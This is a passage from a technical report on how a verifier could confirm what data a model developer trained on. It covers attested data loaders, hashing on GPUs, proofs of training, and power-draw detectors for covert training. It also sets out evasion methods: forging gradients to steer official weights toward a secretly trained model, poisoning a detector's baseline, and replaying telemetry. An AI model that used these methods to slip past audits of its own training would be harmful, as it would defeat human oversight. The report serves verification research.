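| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| One prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
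| Tokenizing and joining 1% of BookCorpus | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |
| Computing statistics on all of BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues summarize the overhead as under 11% for common operations. Their percentages are lower than those in the table because they divide the extra time by the total time with recording. Even by their method, the overhead is 11.2% for the MMLU test, 11.4% for the chat session, and 38% for preparing the dataset.

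The relative overhead varies because adding one record to the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the job is. The GPU needs 43 milliseconds to train GPT-2 on a record and 311 milliseconds to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on one, so hashing adds little time. Computing statistics takes less than 4 milliseconds per record, so hashing dominates. However, the Developer has to prepare the dataset only once and can reuse the result in every later run.

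At the same 2.44 milliseconds per sequence, hashing 20 billion sequences would take roughly 13,700 hours on one processor core, or 14 hours on a thousand cores. That is little computing time for a training run that lasts weeks or months, so the recording method itself is unlikely to stop anyone from attesting a large run.

The multiset total matches its reference value only if the loader reads every record exactly once, but large training runs often repeat some sources and sample only part of others. For partial reading, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, with a separate attestation that the tree and the multiset total describe the same dataset. The corresponding attestation for an ordinary hash took 337.5 seconds on 1% of BookCorpus.

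They also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches through every sequence of messages an attacker could produce. The check confirmed that the signing keys stay secret. It also confirmed that whenever the Verifier accepts a quote, the measured virtual machine was installed, the quoting enclave signed the quote after checking the processor's tag, and the output came from the stated operation on inputs that had entered protected memory. They ran four versions, covering datasets in memory or on disk with public or private outputs, and each took between 2 and 90 seconds.

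This proof covers the message exchange, not the Python code that does the hashing. The Tamarin model treats hashes and signatures as perfect and represents training as an abstract function. It also assumes that the GPU and the virtual machine are already joined, so it does not test what happens if the host reassigns the GPU.

The proof also guarantees less about the order of records than it appears to. For datasets on disk, the formal model assumes that two runs with the same multiset total read their records in the same sequence, and it includes a lemma that such runs produce the same trained model. The assumption holds in the formal model, where the loader reads records 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not for a loader that shuffles, which is the case the multiset hash was chosen for. The supporting proof by hand shows only that each record the loader received was the right one for its index.

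Besides physical attacks, Chantasantitam and colleagues leave out denial of service and side channels. Denial of service matters little here, because a Developer who blocks its own attestation fails the check. They treat side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or power use, as a separate problem with its own published defenses.

### Hashing on the GPU

A loader that hashes data on the CPU can only record data that passes through the CPU. Some training systems use NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which can move data from storage to the GPU without passing through the CPU. Even without GPUDirect, a hash that the CPU takes before sending a batch does not prove that the GPU received the same batch. The encrypted link between them is supposed to guarantee this, but Gu and colleagues could not confirm from NVIDIA's closed code how it protects training data. Hashing on the GPU would make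 the proof less dependent on the link.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) loads each batch into the GPU's memory, hashes it there and only then applies changes such as cropping an image. It uses a lattice hash, a multiset hash that adds short vectors of numbers, and keeps a separate running total for each source in the dataset. This suits real training corpora, which mix material from many providers. Each provider can sign the total for its own data, and the user can check every signature at the end even though the batches were mixed. Checking was only 15% slower with 128 sources than with one.

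With batches of 32, the checks took 76% of the loading time for a text dataset when the CPU ran them and 5% when the GPU did. For an image dataset, the share fell from 41% to 13%. The tests were small, using datasets of 40,000 and 50,000 items on a workstation GPU, and the storage system ran in a compatibility mode that still sent data through the CPU's memory.

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to protect an honest user from a tampered download, so they trust the person who runs the software. A Developer who wants to cheat could change Sentry's code. Sentry runs outside any TEE, and an attested version would need a measured virtual machine that sends the hashing program to the GPU and puts the returned totals into its quote. Sentry's 64-byte total might also be too short, because someone who can invent filler records can search for a combination that adds up to a chosen value, which is easier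 than forging an ordinary hash of the same length.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* speeds up hashing in a similar way. It splits each large array of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and has the processor hash the list of results in order. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that checking a model on the processor and running it on the GPU leaves a gap in which an attacker can alter it, and that doing both on the GPU closes the gap. They list hardware attestation of the GPU's check as a future capability, which depends on a newer Intel technology for connecting devices to protected virtual machines.

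### From approved documents to tokens

The loader's records are sequences of tokens, while a Verifier's list of approved data is likely to contain documents. Suppose an approved document is 700 tokens long, and the Developer's software joins it to the next document and cuts the result at 1,024 tokens. The sequence then contains all of the first document and 324 tokens of the second, so its hash doesn't match that of any document on any Verifier's list.

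The Verifier therefore needs a signed record for each step in between. Each step's program runs in a TEE and produces a quote that covers its code and the hashes of its input and output. The Verifier checks that each step's output hash equals the next step's input hash, from the approved documents to the sequences that the loader read. Chantasantitam and colleagues define an attestation like this for preprocessing, and their attestation for training also includes a hash of the tokenizer.

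The tokenizer must be the agreed one, because a Developer who controls it could make it turn an approved document, such as a cookbook, into any sequence of tokens. The shuffling method must also be the agreed one if shuffling happens before the documents are joined, because it determines which documents share a sequence.

Filtering is harder to attest because developers do so much of it. JoyAI's developers block known malicious web addresses, use one classifier to select languages and another to detect sensitive content, remove near-duplicates, and then filter with two fine-tuned language models. Every classifier's weights would need a measurement, and some classifiers may need their own GPUs. The pipeline also changes. The developers of Beam, another language model, designed their deduplication to run regularly as they add new data (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), and each run would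 need a new attestation.

For some rules, though, the Developer could skip attesting its filters. If the rule is that a model may learn only from approved documents, discarding some of them cannot break it. The Developer can use Merkle proofs to show that every remaining document belongs to the approved collection, and keep its filters secret. If the rule requires filtering, such as a duty to remove certain biological data, the filters need attestation. Tokenizing and joining need attestation under both kinds of rule because they change the bytes.

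The loader could also tokenize the documents itself, which would remove a step from the chain. But it would then have to process documents of varying length and format, and the added complexity would make it more vulnerable to malicious files.

Of the published systems, *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, covers the most of this chain. It runs each stage of a model's production in a TDX virtual machine, hashes the stage's inputs and outputs, and signs a record of the stage. Each record contains the hash of the signed record for every input, so a Verifier can trace the finished model back through fine-tuning and data preparation as far as the records go.

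The records then go into a public log. Spoczynski and colleagues adapted Rekor, an existing log for software signatures, which stores its entries in a Merkle tree that only grows. Nobody can remove or rewrite an entry unnoticed, because the tree's root hash would change. This makes it difficult for a Developer to show different histories to different Verifiers. The log can also reveal which files the Developer used, since anyone who holds a file can hash it and look for a match. Publishing only the hash of a large collection reveals much less than publishing a hash for every document.

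Atlas was tested on fine-tuning a version of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and on a model that ranks search results. It added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating the records. The paper calls these results preliminary.

Chantasantitam and colleagues note that Atlas hashes whole files, which leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use gap when a loader samples records from disk during training. They also note that it leaves the GPU's work outside the protected system. Spoczynski and colleagues plan to add GPU attestation and training on several machines. They also say that the log lets people detect inputs that a producer failed to declare, but this can be true only of inputs that passed through the Atlas software, because the log has no trace of jobs that ran elsewhere. A complete design would probably combine Atlas's public log and linked records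 with a loader that hashes each data record as it is used.

### Bytes and meaning

All of these records are limited because a hash identifies an exact string of bytes. If two long documents differ only in the spelling of "colour", comparing their hashes won't reveal that they are nearly identical.

Two documents that look identical on a screen can have different hashes because one contains invisible characters, and both can end up in a training set. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes experiments that added invisible characters to text as a watermark, then ran the text through reconstructions of the data-cleaning pipelines that language-model developers use. The marks survived every pipeline, except for seven characters that the pipeline for the Pile filters out.

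Any edit to a document changes its hash, which affects two kinds of rule differently. If the rule is a list of approved documents, hashes are good evidence of compliance, because an edited document no longer matches the list and the check rejects it. The check may also reject an honest Developer's data if their software changed the line endings, so the parties have to agree on exact bytes beforehand. If the rule is a list of forbidden documents, hashes are almost worthless as evidence, because the Developer can add a comma to each document and pass.

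AI developers have the same problem when they remove duplicates, and they do not rely on exact hashes to solve it. Beam's developers start with exact matching, then use a fast approximate method to find documents that share many short runs of tokens, and finally compare those candidates by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. To keep test questions out of the training data, they discard any document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item.

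An agreed program could apply the same test to forbidden texts inside protected memory and put the result into a quote. The test would catch light edits, but it would probably miss a paraphrase or a translation, which would share few 13-token runs with the original. Liu and Sharma store a rolling hash alongside the secure hash of each batch. A rolling hash is a fast fingerprint that a program can update as it slides along a text, and it lets a Verifier check whether a particular fragment was used. An edited document would still match wherever the Developer had left a long enough passage unchanged.

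## What the batch log proves about the trained model

A complete and accurate batch log supports only the claim that the loader delivered certain data. To treat the log as evidence about a model, the Verifier must also accept that this data changed the model's weights and that nothing else changed them, which is the exclusivity premise. Whether the data changed the weights depends on the training program and the accelerators as well as the loader. Exclusivity is the hardest of the three claims to support, because data can reach a model by routes that bypass the loader.

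### One signature for the data, the code and the weights

A quote containing the hash of the batch log does not link the log to a separate file of weights. The Developer could have run the loader on approved data, discarded the result and presented weights from a different run. If one signature covers the hashes of both the log and the weights, the Developer can't pair the log from one run with the weights from another.

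The signature also has to cover the training program. Otherwise the Developer could write a program that reads every batch, multiplies each gradient by zero, copies in finished weights from the disk and has the TEE sign their hash. The log and the hash in the quote would both be correct, but the data would have had no effect on the model. The Verifier can only tell how the program got from the data to the weights by checking the measured code.

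*Laminator*'s proof of training is a single signature over the hashes of the dataset, the architecture file, the training settings and the resulting weights. The SGX enclave's measurement covers the training scripts and the PyTorch library they use. A modified version of Python's file-opening function hashes each input while copying it into memory, so the Developer can't swap a file between hashing and use.

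The tests used an Intel server processor and no GPU. The six models had between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters and were trained on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the time for a proof of training. That was for the smallest model, whose whole job lasted 11 seconds. For the image and text models, the increase was 0.01% or less. These percentages compare each job with the same job already running in the enclave, so they leave out any time the enclave itself adds. The slowest job, for a text model with 2 million parameters, took almost 60 hours.

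Producing a frontier model also takes many jobs, and someone has to connect their records. *ExclaveFL* does this for federated learning, in which several organizations train on their own data and a coordinator combines their updates. Each step runs in its own confidential virtual machine and signs the hashes of its code, inputs and outputs, like the attested data-preparation steps in the previous section. An auditor then joins the records into a graph, linking two steps when one's output is the other's input.

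Cheating changes the graph in ways the auditor can see. If someone alters an update on its way to the coordinator, the hashes no longer match, so a line is missing from the graph. If a participant skips an agreed step, such as removing personal information from its data, no record of that step leads into the training step. If a participant changes the code, the code's hash isn't on the approved list.

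The graph also helps establish exclusivity, meaning that no unrecorded input went into the final weights. The auditor starts from the hash of those weights and works backwards. Exclusivity holds if every step used approved code and every input was either the output of another accepted step or an item the Verifier had approved. Training runs that the Developer carried out elsewhere don't matter, because their results could affect these weights only as an input, which the graph would show. However, each record proves only that the step was run at least once. The Developer could have run the same step many times with different data and kept the other results.

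The system slowed GPT-2 training by less than 10% on four machines with an H100 each, compared with unprotected machines, and slowed all six tested models by less than 12%. An auditor needs about 19 seconds to check the records of 100 participants over 1,000 rounds. In the full design, AMD's separate security processor signs each record directly, so no secret key sits in memory where the machine's owner might read it. That requires a change to AMD's firmware, so the prototype used a software signer on the main processor instead.

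### When the GPU is unprotected

Many data centers have GPUs with no confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's V100 and A100. A Developer there could still run the loader in a TEE on the CPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, published in September 2026, describes a problem with this setup in differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. The training program shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim it was added.

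If the CPU's TEE holds the official weights and the GPU computes the gradients, the TEE can record which batch it sent but can't verify that the gradient it gets back was computed from that batch. The Developer can secretly train a second model on any data, then return false gradients that move the official weights toward the second model's weights.

In the simplest kind of training, the new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient. If an official weight is 0.50, the same weight in the secret model is 0.80, and the learning rate is 0.1, the GPU can return a gradient of −3. The official weight then becomes 0.50 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.80 in a single step. The batch log would have no errors, but the model would contain whatever the secret model had learned.

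Doing all the training inside the CPU's TEE prevents this, but it took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as GPU training on the language tasks in the paper. The proposed repair is to recompute only some steps. The GPU has to submit its gradient first. The TEE then makes a secret random draw and, with probability p, recomputes the gradient itself from the same batch. Because the draw comes after the submission, the Developer can't cheat only on the steps that will escape a check. If it forges M gradients, the probability that the TEE catches at least one is

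1 − (1 − p)^M

If the TEE checks 10% of steps, it has a 10% chance of catching a single forged step, a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of fifty.

CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently, so even an honest Developer's gradients don't exactly match the TEE's. Any tolerance for rounding lets a dishonest Developer push the weights a little on every step. The TEE therefore adds up the discrepancies it finds on checked steps and stops the run if the total passes a limit. When a discrepancy is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision before deciding.

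The TEE runs its checks in the background while training continues, and issues a certificate only after all of them pass. On the language tasks, which fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa, checking 10% of steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to training time, and checking 15% added 11.7% to 30.2%. Both models are small by current standards, and the timing tests used one GPU.

The method deliberately tolerates fewer than 50 forged steps in a run. The evidence for this threshold is that 50 forged steps, in attacks that placed them at the most effective moments, improved the model's score by less than one point on five tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth. But these experiments measured the model's overall quality and how much it revealed about individual records. They did not test whether 49 forged steps could plant a backdoor or teach a narrow skill, either of which would matter more to someone enforcing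 a rule about training data.

The threshold also depends on the cap on gradient length, which prevents the one-step jump in the example above. Even with the cap, 120 forged steps raised accuracy on an image task from 72% to 85% in the setting with the least noise, compared with 92% for training without noise. An attested loader that relies on spot checks would need a similar cap, and would have to check enough steps to catch the smallest harmful number of forged ones. If that number were five, a 99% chance of catching at least one would require recomputing 60% of all steps, which would eliminate most of the saving in computation.

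The accelerator can also check the data itself. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, added experimental security hardware to an AI chip made by Graphcore. They describe it as the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing. Their scheme doesn't require trusting the host CPU. The data supplier divides the data into blocks of up to one kilobyte, encrypts each block and attaches a tag that reveals any change. Circuits on the chip check each tag as the block arrives, and the program on the chip checks that the block has the expected number. The host therefore can't alter, swap or reorder blocks without being detected.

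The same protection covers the program, the starting weights and the saved checkpoints. The chip signs a report containing a hash of the job's description, and each party can compile the agreed training script to confirm that the description matches. The design is meant to produce a model bit-for-bit identical to the result of an undisturbed run. Overhead was under 5% on a development board. The prototype did not encrypt the links between chips, so a person with physical access could tamper with a job that used several chips.

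The Graphcore scheme also doesn't check that the data is approved, which a rule about data would require. The tag proves that a block came from someone who holds the encryption key, and in a check on a Developer, the Developer would hold that key. The chip would also have to compare the data with hashes that the Verifier accepts. Hashing on a GPU in confidential mode, as discussed in the previous section, would come close to this on current hardware.

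### Data that bypasses the loader

Even if the loader, the training program and the GPU all run as agreed, several hard cases remain.

A training program can read a batch and then ignore it, for example by setting the learning rate to zero for that step. This doesn't violate a rule that only limits what a model may learn from, but it can get around a rule that requires training on certain safety examples or caps the share of some type of data. To get under a cap, a Developer could add filler batches to the log and have the program ignore them. The Verifier would have to detect this by examining the measured code. Honest programs also skip updates, for example when a number grows too large for its format, so the agreed program should log every skip.

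Data can also be hidden in the code. At two bytes per token, 100 million tokens take up 200 megabytes, which is easy to overlook in a software package of several gigabytes. If the Verifier had approved the package without looking inside, the measurement would still match the expected value, because the approved package already contained the hidden text. Building the package from source code and refusing any large block of unexplained data would prevent this simple form of hiding. A subtler program could train the model to imitate the answers of a second model that had learned from forbidden data, so the second model's weights should count as training data.

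Starting weights are an even better hiding place, because they can hold everything an earlier run learned. *Laminator*'s signed statement does not list them, which is harmless if the measured script always starts from random numbers. However, whoever sets up the software that runs Python inside the enclave can name "allowed files", and a script could load weights from one of these without any integrity check. The enclave's measurement covers this configuration, so a Verifier who reads the configuration can find the exception.

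*ExclaveFL* closes the gap by including the hash of the incoming model in each training record. Vaswani and colleagues go further by having the chip derive each checkpoint's key from secret numbers that all the parties contribute, so a job can resume only from a checkpoint they have agreed on. An attested loader needs an equivalent rule that the program must either generate the starting weights from a seed the Verifier helped choose or accept only the output of an earlier attested run.

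Text that the model generates during training is harder to check. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grading program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The answers don't exist beforehand, so no approved list can contain their hashes, and the Verifier can only check where they came from. *Laminator* provides signed statements that a given model produced a given output from a given input. With these statements, the Verifier could use the log to trace each generated answer back to attested prompts, weights and grading code. The hardware signature takes 23 to 32 milliseconds, which is slow for a single answer but negligible if one signature covers thousands.

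A list of approved documents can't cover everything a model takes in if it uses outside tools during training. Unapproved text enters when the model searches the web while practicing a task, or when its grader calls a service on another company's computers. The Developer could record all of this text, but the Verifier could judge it only after it had arrived. Strictly enforcing the list requires cutting off outside connections during training.

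The last case is fine-tuning after the attested run ends. The record of the original run stays valid, but the new weights have a different hash, so a Verifier who compares the hashes will see the change. This comparison might miss an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model's behavior while the main file stays the same. The Verifier therefore has to check everything that the serving program loads.

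### How little extra data it takes

Suppose a pretraining run reads 15 trillion tokens and the Developer secretly adds 100 million, about the size of the collection of Wikipedia text on which *ExclaveFL* trained GPT-2. The extra share is

100,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000067, or 0.00067%

Suppose the run occupies 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, which is 21.6 million GPU-hours. At the same speed per token, training on the extra data would take 144 GPU-hours. The cluster would finish in 52 seconds, and one server with eight GPUs would take 18 hours, if the model fits on it.

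Some fine-tunes need fewer than 100 million tokens. The 52,000 instruction-response pairs in Chantasantitam and colleagues' fine-tuning tests would total about 53 million tokens even at 1,024 tokens each. Spreading 100 million tokens thinly through a long pretraining run would probably change the model little, but if the Developer used that many tokens on one narrow subject in a fine-tune at the end, the model could learn a good deal about it.

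A rule about all of the training data is therefore much harder to verify than a rule about 90% of it. Even if a Verifier accounted for 99.99% of the GPU-hours in this example, the remaining 2,160 hours would be enough to process the extra data fifteen times.

### Accounting for the site or for the weights

The Developer can support exclusivity by attesting nearly all the computing at a site. It runs every accelerator in a protected mode, and the Verifier checks that the signed logs account for each chip's time. If they do, no chips at the site would be free for a secret run.

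The obvious weakness is that the Developer may have chips elsewhere. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips that each carry a processor able to prove what the chip has done. They expect some governments or companies to try to evade the system by secretly building chips or by stockpiling chips without the extra processor. They think secretly developing a frontier model would take many compromised chips, but a few would be enough for illicit fine-tuning, and smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one.

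Aarne and Petrie suggest checking for tampering by examining one in every thousand finished devices, which gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. By the same formula, a Developer with eight tampered chips would escape detection more than 99% of the time.

They propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centers, with national intelligence agencies searching for violations. They accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but expect that the system could govern the most powerful models. This answer is good for pretraining, which nobody can hide on a few servers, but weaker for fine-tuning, because the Developer already has the weights and only has to copy them to a server that the Verifier doesn't know about.

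The other way to support exclusivity is to check the model's weights instead of the training site. The Verifier accepts a model only if its hash appears in a signed log as the final output of a fully traced run. If the Developer secretly fine-tunes the model anywhere, the hash changes and the Verifier rejects it. This check requires no inspectors or chip registry, and published systems such as *ExclaveFL* already produce the kind of record it needs.

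The batch log proves only that a clean model exists, and the Developer might be using a different one. It could keep the clean weights for inspections and serve its customers from an altered copy. The Verifier could respond by requiring the Developer to run the model in a TEE that loads only logged weights and signs its answers, as *Laminator* does on a small scale. Customers could then check that their answers came from the approved model. This doesn't help with a model that the Developer uses only internally, because no outsider receives the answers.

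The choice therefore depends on what the rule covers. If it covers models that a company sells or releases, checking the weights takes less work and is stricter, since it catches even a tiny fine-tune. If it covers what a Developer may train at all, the Verifier has to account for the Developer's computing, and can realistically expect to rule out large secret runs but not small ones.

### Detecting undeclared training from power use

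A Verifier can also account for a site's computing with its own meters, which don't depend on signatures from the Developer's chips. The simplest method is to compare a chip's electricity use with the work the Developer has declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing this comparison could miss.

The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the Developer controls. The Developer can do its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the saved energy on hidden work. If energy is the only limit, and ignoring idle power and cooling, the most it can hide, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

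h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. Suppose the declared work uses half the machine's capacity, each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy, and each hidden operation uses 0.5. The Developer can then hide 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.0) ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, or half the machine's capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

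Kimpson and colleagues used measurements of NVIDIA A100 GPUs to put the worst case for hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions, with the Verifier able to rerun the declared work, the worst case falls to 0.059 times that capacity. This is still almost 9,000 times the share of computing that the 100 million extra tokens would need, so energy totals are too coarse to rule out a fine-tune.

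Recognizing the type of work is more promising, because training and inference draw power differently. A training step ends with an optimizer update, which mostly moves data in and out of memory and so draws less power than the rest of the step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

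Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four. The fourth disguise, which mixed large amounts of inference with small updates to an adapter, was the hardest to catch. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an update. Defeating this disguise matters because a Developer would use small adapter updates for a quick secret fine-tune.

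A Verifier could instead use the chip's own telemetry, which is its software reports of power, temperature and memory traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari that averaged 98.2% accuracy with telemetry across twenty types of disguise, but only 42.6% on adapter updates diluted with inference. Telemetry needs no extra equipment, but the Developer's software reads the counters, so a dishonest Developer could replay readings from an innocent job.

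Both studies taught a classifier to recognize training from examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead trained a detector only on the declared work, so that it flags anything else. The test used 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200 running a 168-million-parameter model, and the declared work was inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

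The baseline recording is the weak point because the Developer's machine produces it. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, and the detector stopped catching the best-hidden run altogether. The Verifier would have had no warning, because the detector raised no extra alarms on declared work. Ordinary training still triggered the alarm, so using it as a test would not have revealed the problem either. The Verifier has to witness the baseline recording and test the detector with training that closely resembles the declared work.

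If these results hold on larger machines, they would make secret fine-tuning at a monitored site much riskier. The 18-hour job on eight GPUs would give the detector about 13,000 windows per GPU. But neither probe study measured more than one GPU, and Kimpson did not test adapter updates diluted with inference.

The detectors also look for training where the Developer has declared inference or idle time. On a cluster that has declared training, they would not reveal which data it was using. An alarm also doesn't prove that a model learned anything. Kimpson's detector flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates, and also flagged undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

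## Whether the proof reaches a whole training cluster

The power studies measured one GPU at a time. Signed evidence has a similar limit, because one quote describes one confidential virtual machine. The 10,000-GPU run in the earlier example would fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers, so a flawless quote and batch log from one server would cover about 0.08% of the data.

Collecting 1,250 quotes is not enough either, because the servers exchange data throughout training. In data parallelism, the most common arrangement, many copies of the model each process a different share of the batch, then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce so that they all make the same update. Developers also split models that are too large for one GPU. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of a single layer among several GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. Every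 weight in the finished model therefore depends on messages passed between GPUs at every step, so the proof has to cover those messages as well as the machines.

Those messages can travel over PCIe between a GPU and its host processor, over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection) between GPUs in the same server or rack, and over a network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers. A Verifier cares more about tampering on these links than about eavesdropping, because the Developer may read its own gradients but must not be able to replace them.

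### What each generation of chip protects

NVIDIA first released GPU confidential computing in 2023, for its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. The original mode pairs one GPU with one confidential virtual machine. The October 2025 operations guide from NVIDIA (2025) shows that a program in this mode gets a "not supported" error if it requests direct access to another GPU's memory.

Hopper later gained a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it as giving one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. The system encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption from the NVLink traffic between GPUs to improve performance. NVIDIA also extended attestation to the switches, so a full check of one server involves a processor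 quote and evidence from twelve NVIDIA chips. That evidence shows what firmware the chips run, but it would not reveal a device on the circuit board that altered gradients between GPUs.

The next generation, Blackwell, has circuits that encrypt NVLink. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted links between them, but some users had to wait for the software. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that NVLink did not appear in a confidential machine with eight GPUs. A reply promises support in an upcoming release, and a user then confirms that it works on eight B200s with NVIDIA's 590 driver.

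In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink. The protection slowed training by 10% to 13% in the better configurations. The study measured only performance and assumed that the protection works.

These results contradict Ansari's claim in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that GPU confidential computing did not yet support multi-GPU workloads. Ansari took the claim from an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues, which added that NVIDIA had suggested support would come in its next generation. The claim was already out of date for a single server when Ansari repeated it. Eight-GPU support doesn't change Ansari's larger point that trusted hardware could not yet attest a full frontier run, which needs hundreds or thousands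 of accelerators.

NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the boundary to a whole rack, which NVIDIA describes as one security domain. NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in January 2026, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the NVLink connections. The platform was in production by June 2026, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

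| Generation and mode | Support | Largest protected group | Links between its GPUs | Groups in a 10,000-GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | From 2023 | 1 GPU | None | 10,000 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | By August 2025 | 8 GPUs | Not encrypted | 1,250 |
| Blackwell B200 | By June 2026 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | 1,250 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Announced January 2026 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | 139 |

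The table leaves out the 72-GPU racks of the Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300, which use NVIDIA's Grace processor, because the evidence about them conflicts. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Grace does not support Arm's confidential-computing standard because NVIDIA fixed the processor's design before Arm finished the standard. Without that support, Grace cannot host the kind of protected virtual machine that the other platforms rely on. But in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a reply to a user asking about the GB200 says the missing support is specific to one small Grace-Blackwell chip.

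NVIDIA's 2026 support matrix for its enterprise software lists the GB300 rack as "bare metal only", meaning without virtual machines. NVIDIA now offers "Confidential Bare Metal" to AI labs that run their own dedicated machines. The lab operates and verifies the environment, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. In a training check, however, the lab is the party under suspicion, so the product would help a Verifier only if the attestation also covered all the software the lab controls.

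### Traffic between servers

Large clusters usually move gradients with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card copy data straight to or from a GPU's memory. NVIDIA's operations guide lists it as unsupported in the protected modes for Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data must instead travel from the GPU to its server's processor, then to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. They did not measure this route.

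On these chips, software has to protect the traffic between servers. The network card is outside the protected virtual machine, so the training program must encrypt each gradient before passing it to the card and check an authentication tag on each gradient it receives. If the program skips either step, attestation can still succeed on both servers, because each is running the program that its attestation identifies.

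The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for bringing a PCIe device inside a confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid expect that direct transfers could happen within the protected boundary if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, but the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet shipping for their system.

Vera Rubin's hardware encryption stops at the edge of the rack, and NVIDIA connects racks with InfiniBand and Ethernet. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA networking software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. A Verifier would also need to know which machines held the encryption keys. Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), presented a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing at a conference in June 2026. One challenge they listed was binding separate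 components into one trusted system, since an attacker may relay one component's evidence or substitute another component.

### Assembling one proof from many machines

No published system attests a large pretraining run across a cluster, but existing parts suggest a design. Its center is a coordinator, a small program that runs in its own confidential virtual machine, decides which machines may join and merges their logs. The Verifier approves the coordinator's code in advance. A machine joins as follows:

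1. The machine's confidential virtual machine checks its GPUs and switches and creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves protected memory.
2. The machine requests a quote whose report data is a hash of its public key, its GPU reports and a fresh nonce from the coordinator.
3. The coordinator checks all of this against the list of approved software and firmware. It also counts the GPUs.
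4. If everything matches, the coordinator signs a certificate that gives the machine a numbered slot in the run and an expiry time. Otherwise it refuses.
5. The machines exchange gradients only over connections that both ends authenticate with valid certificates.

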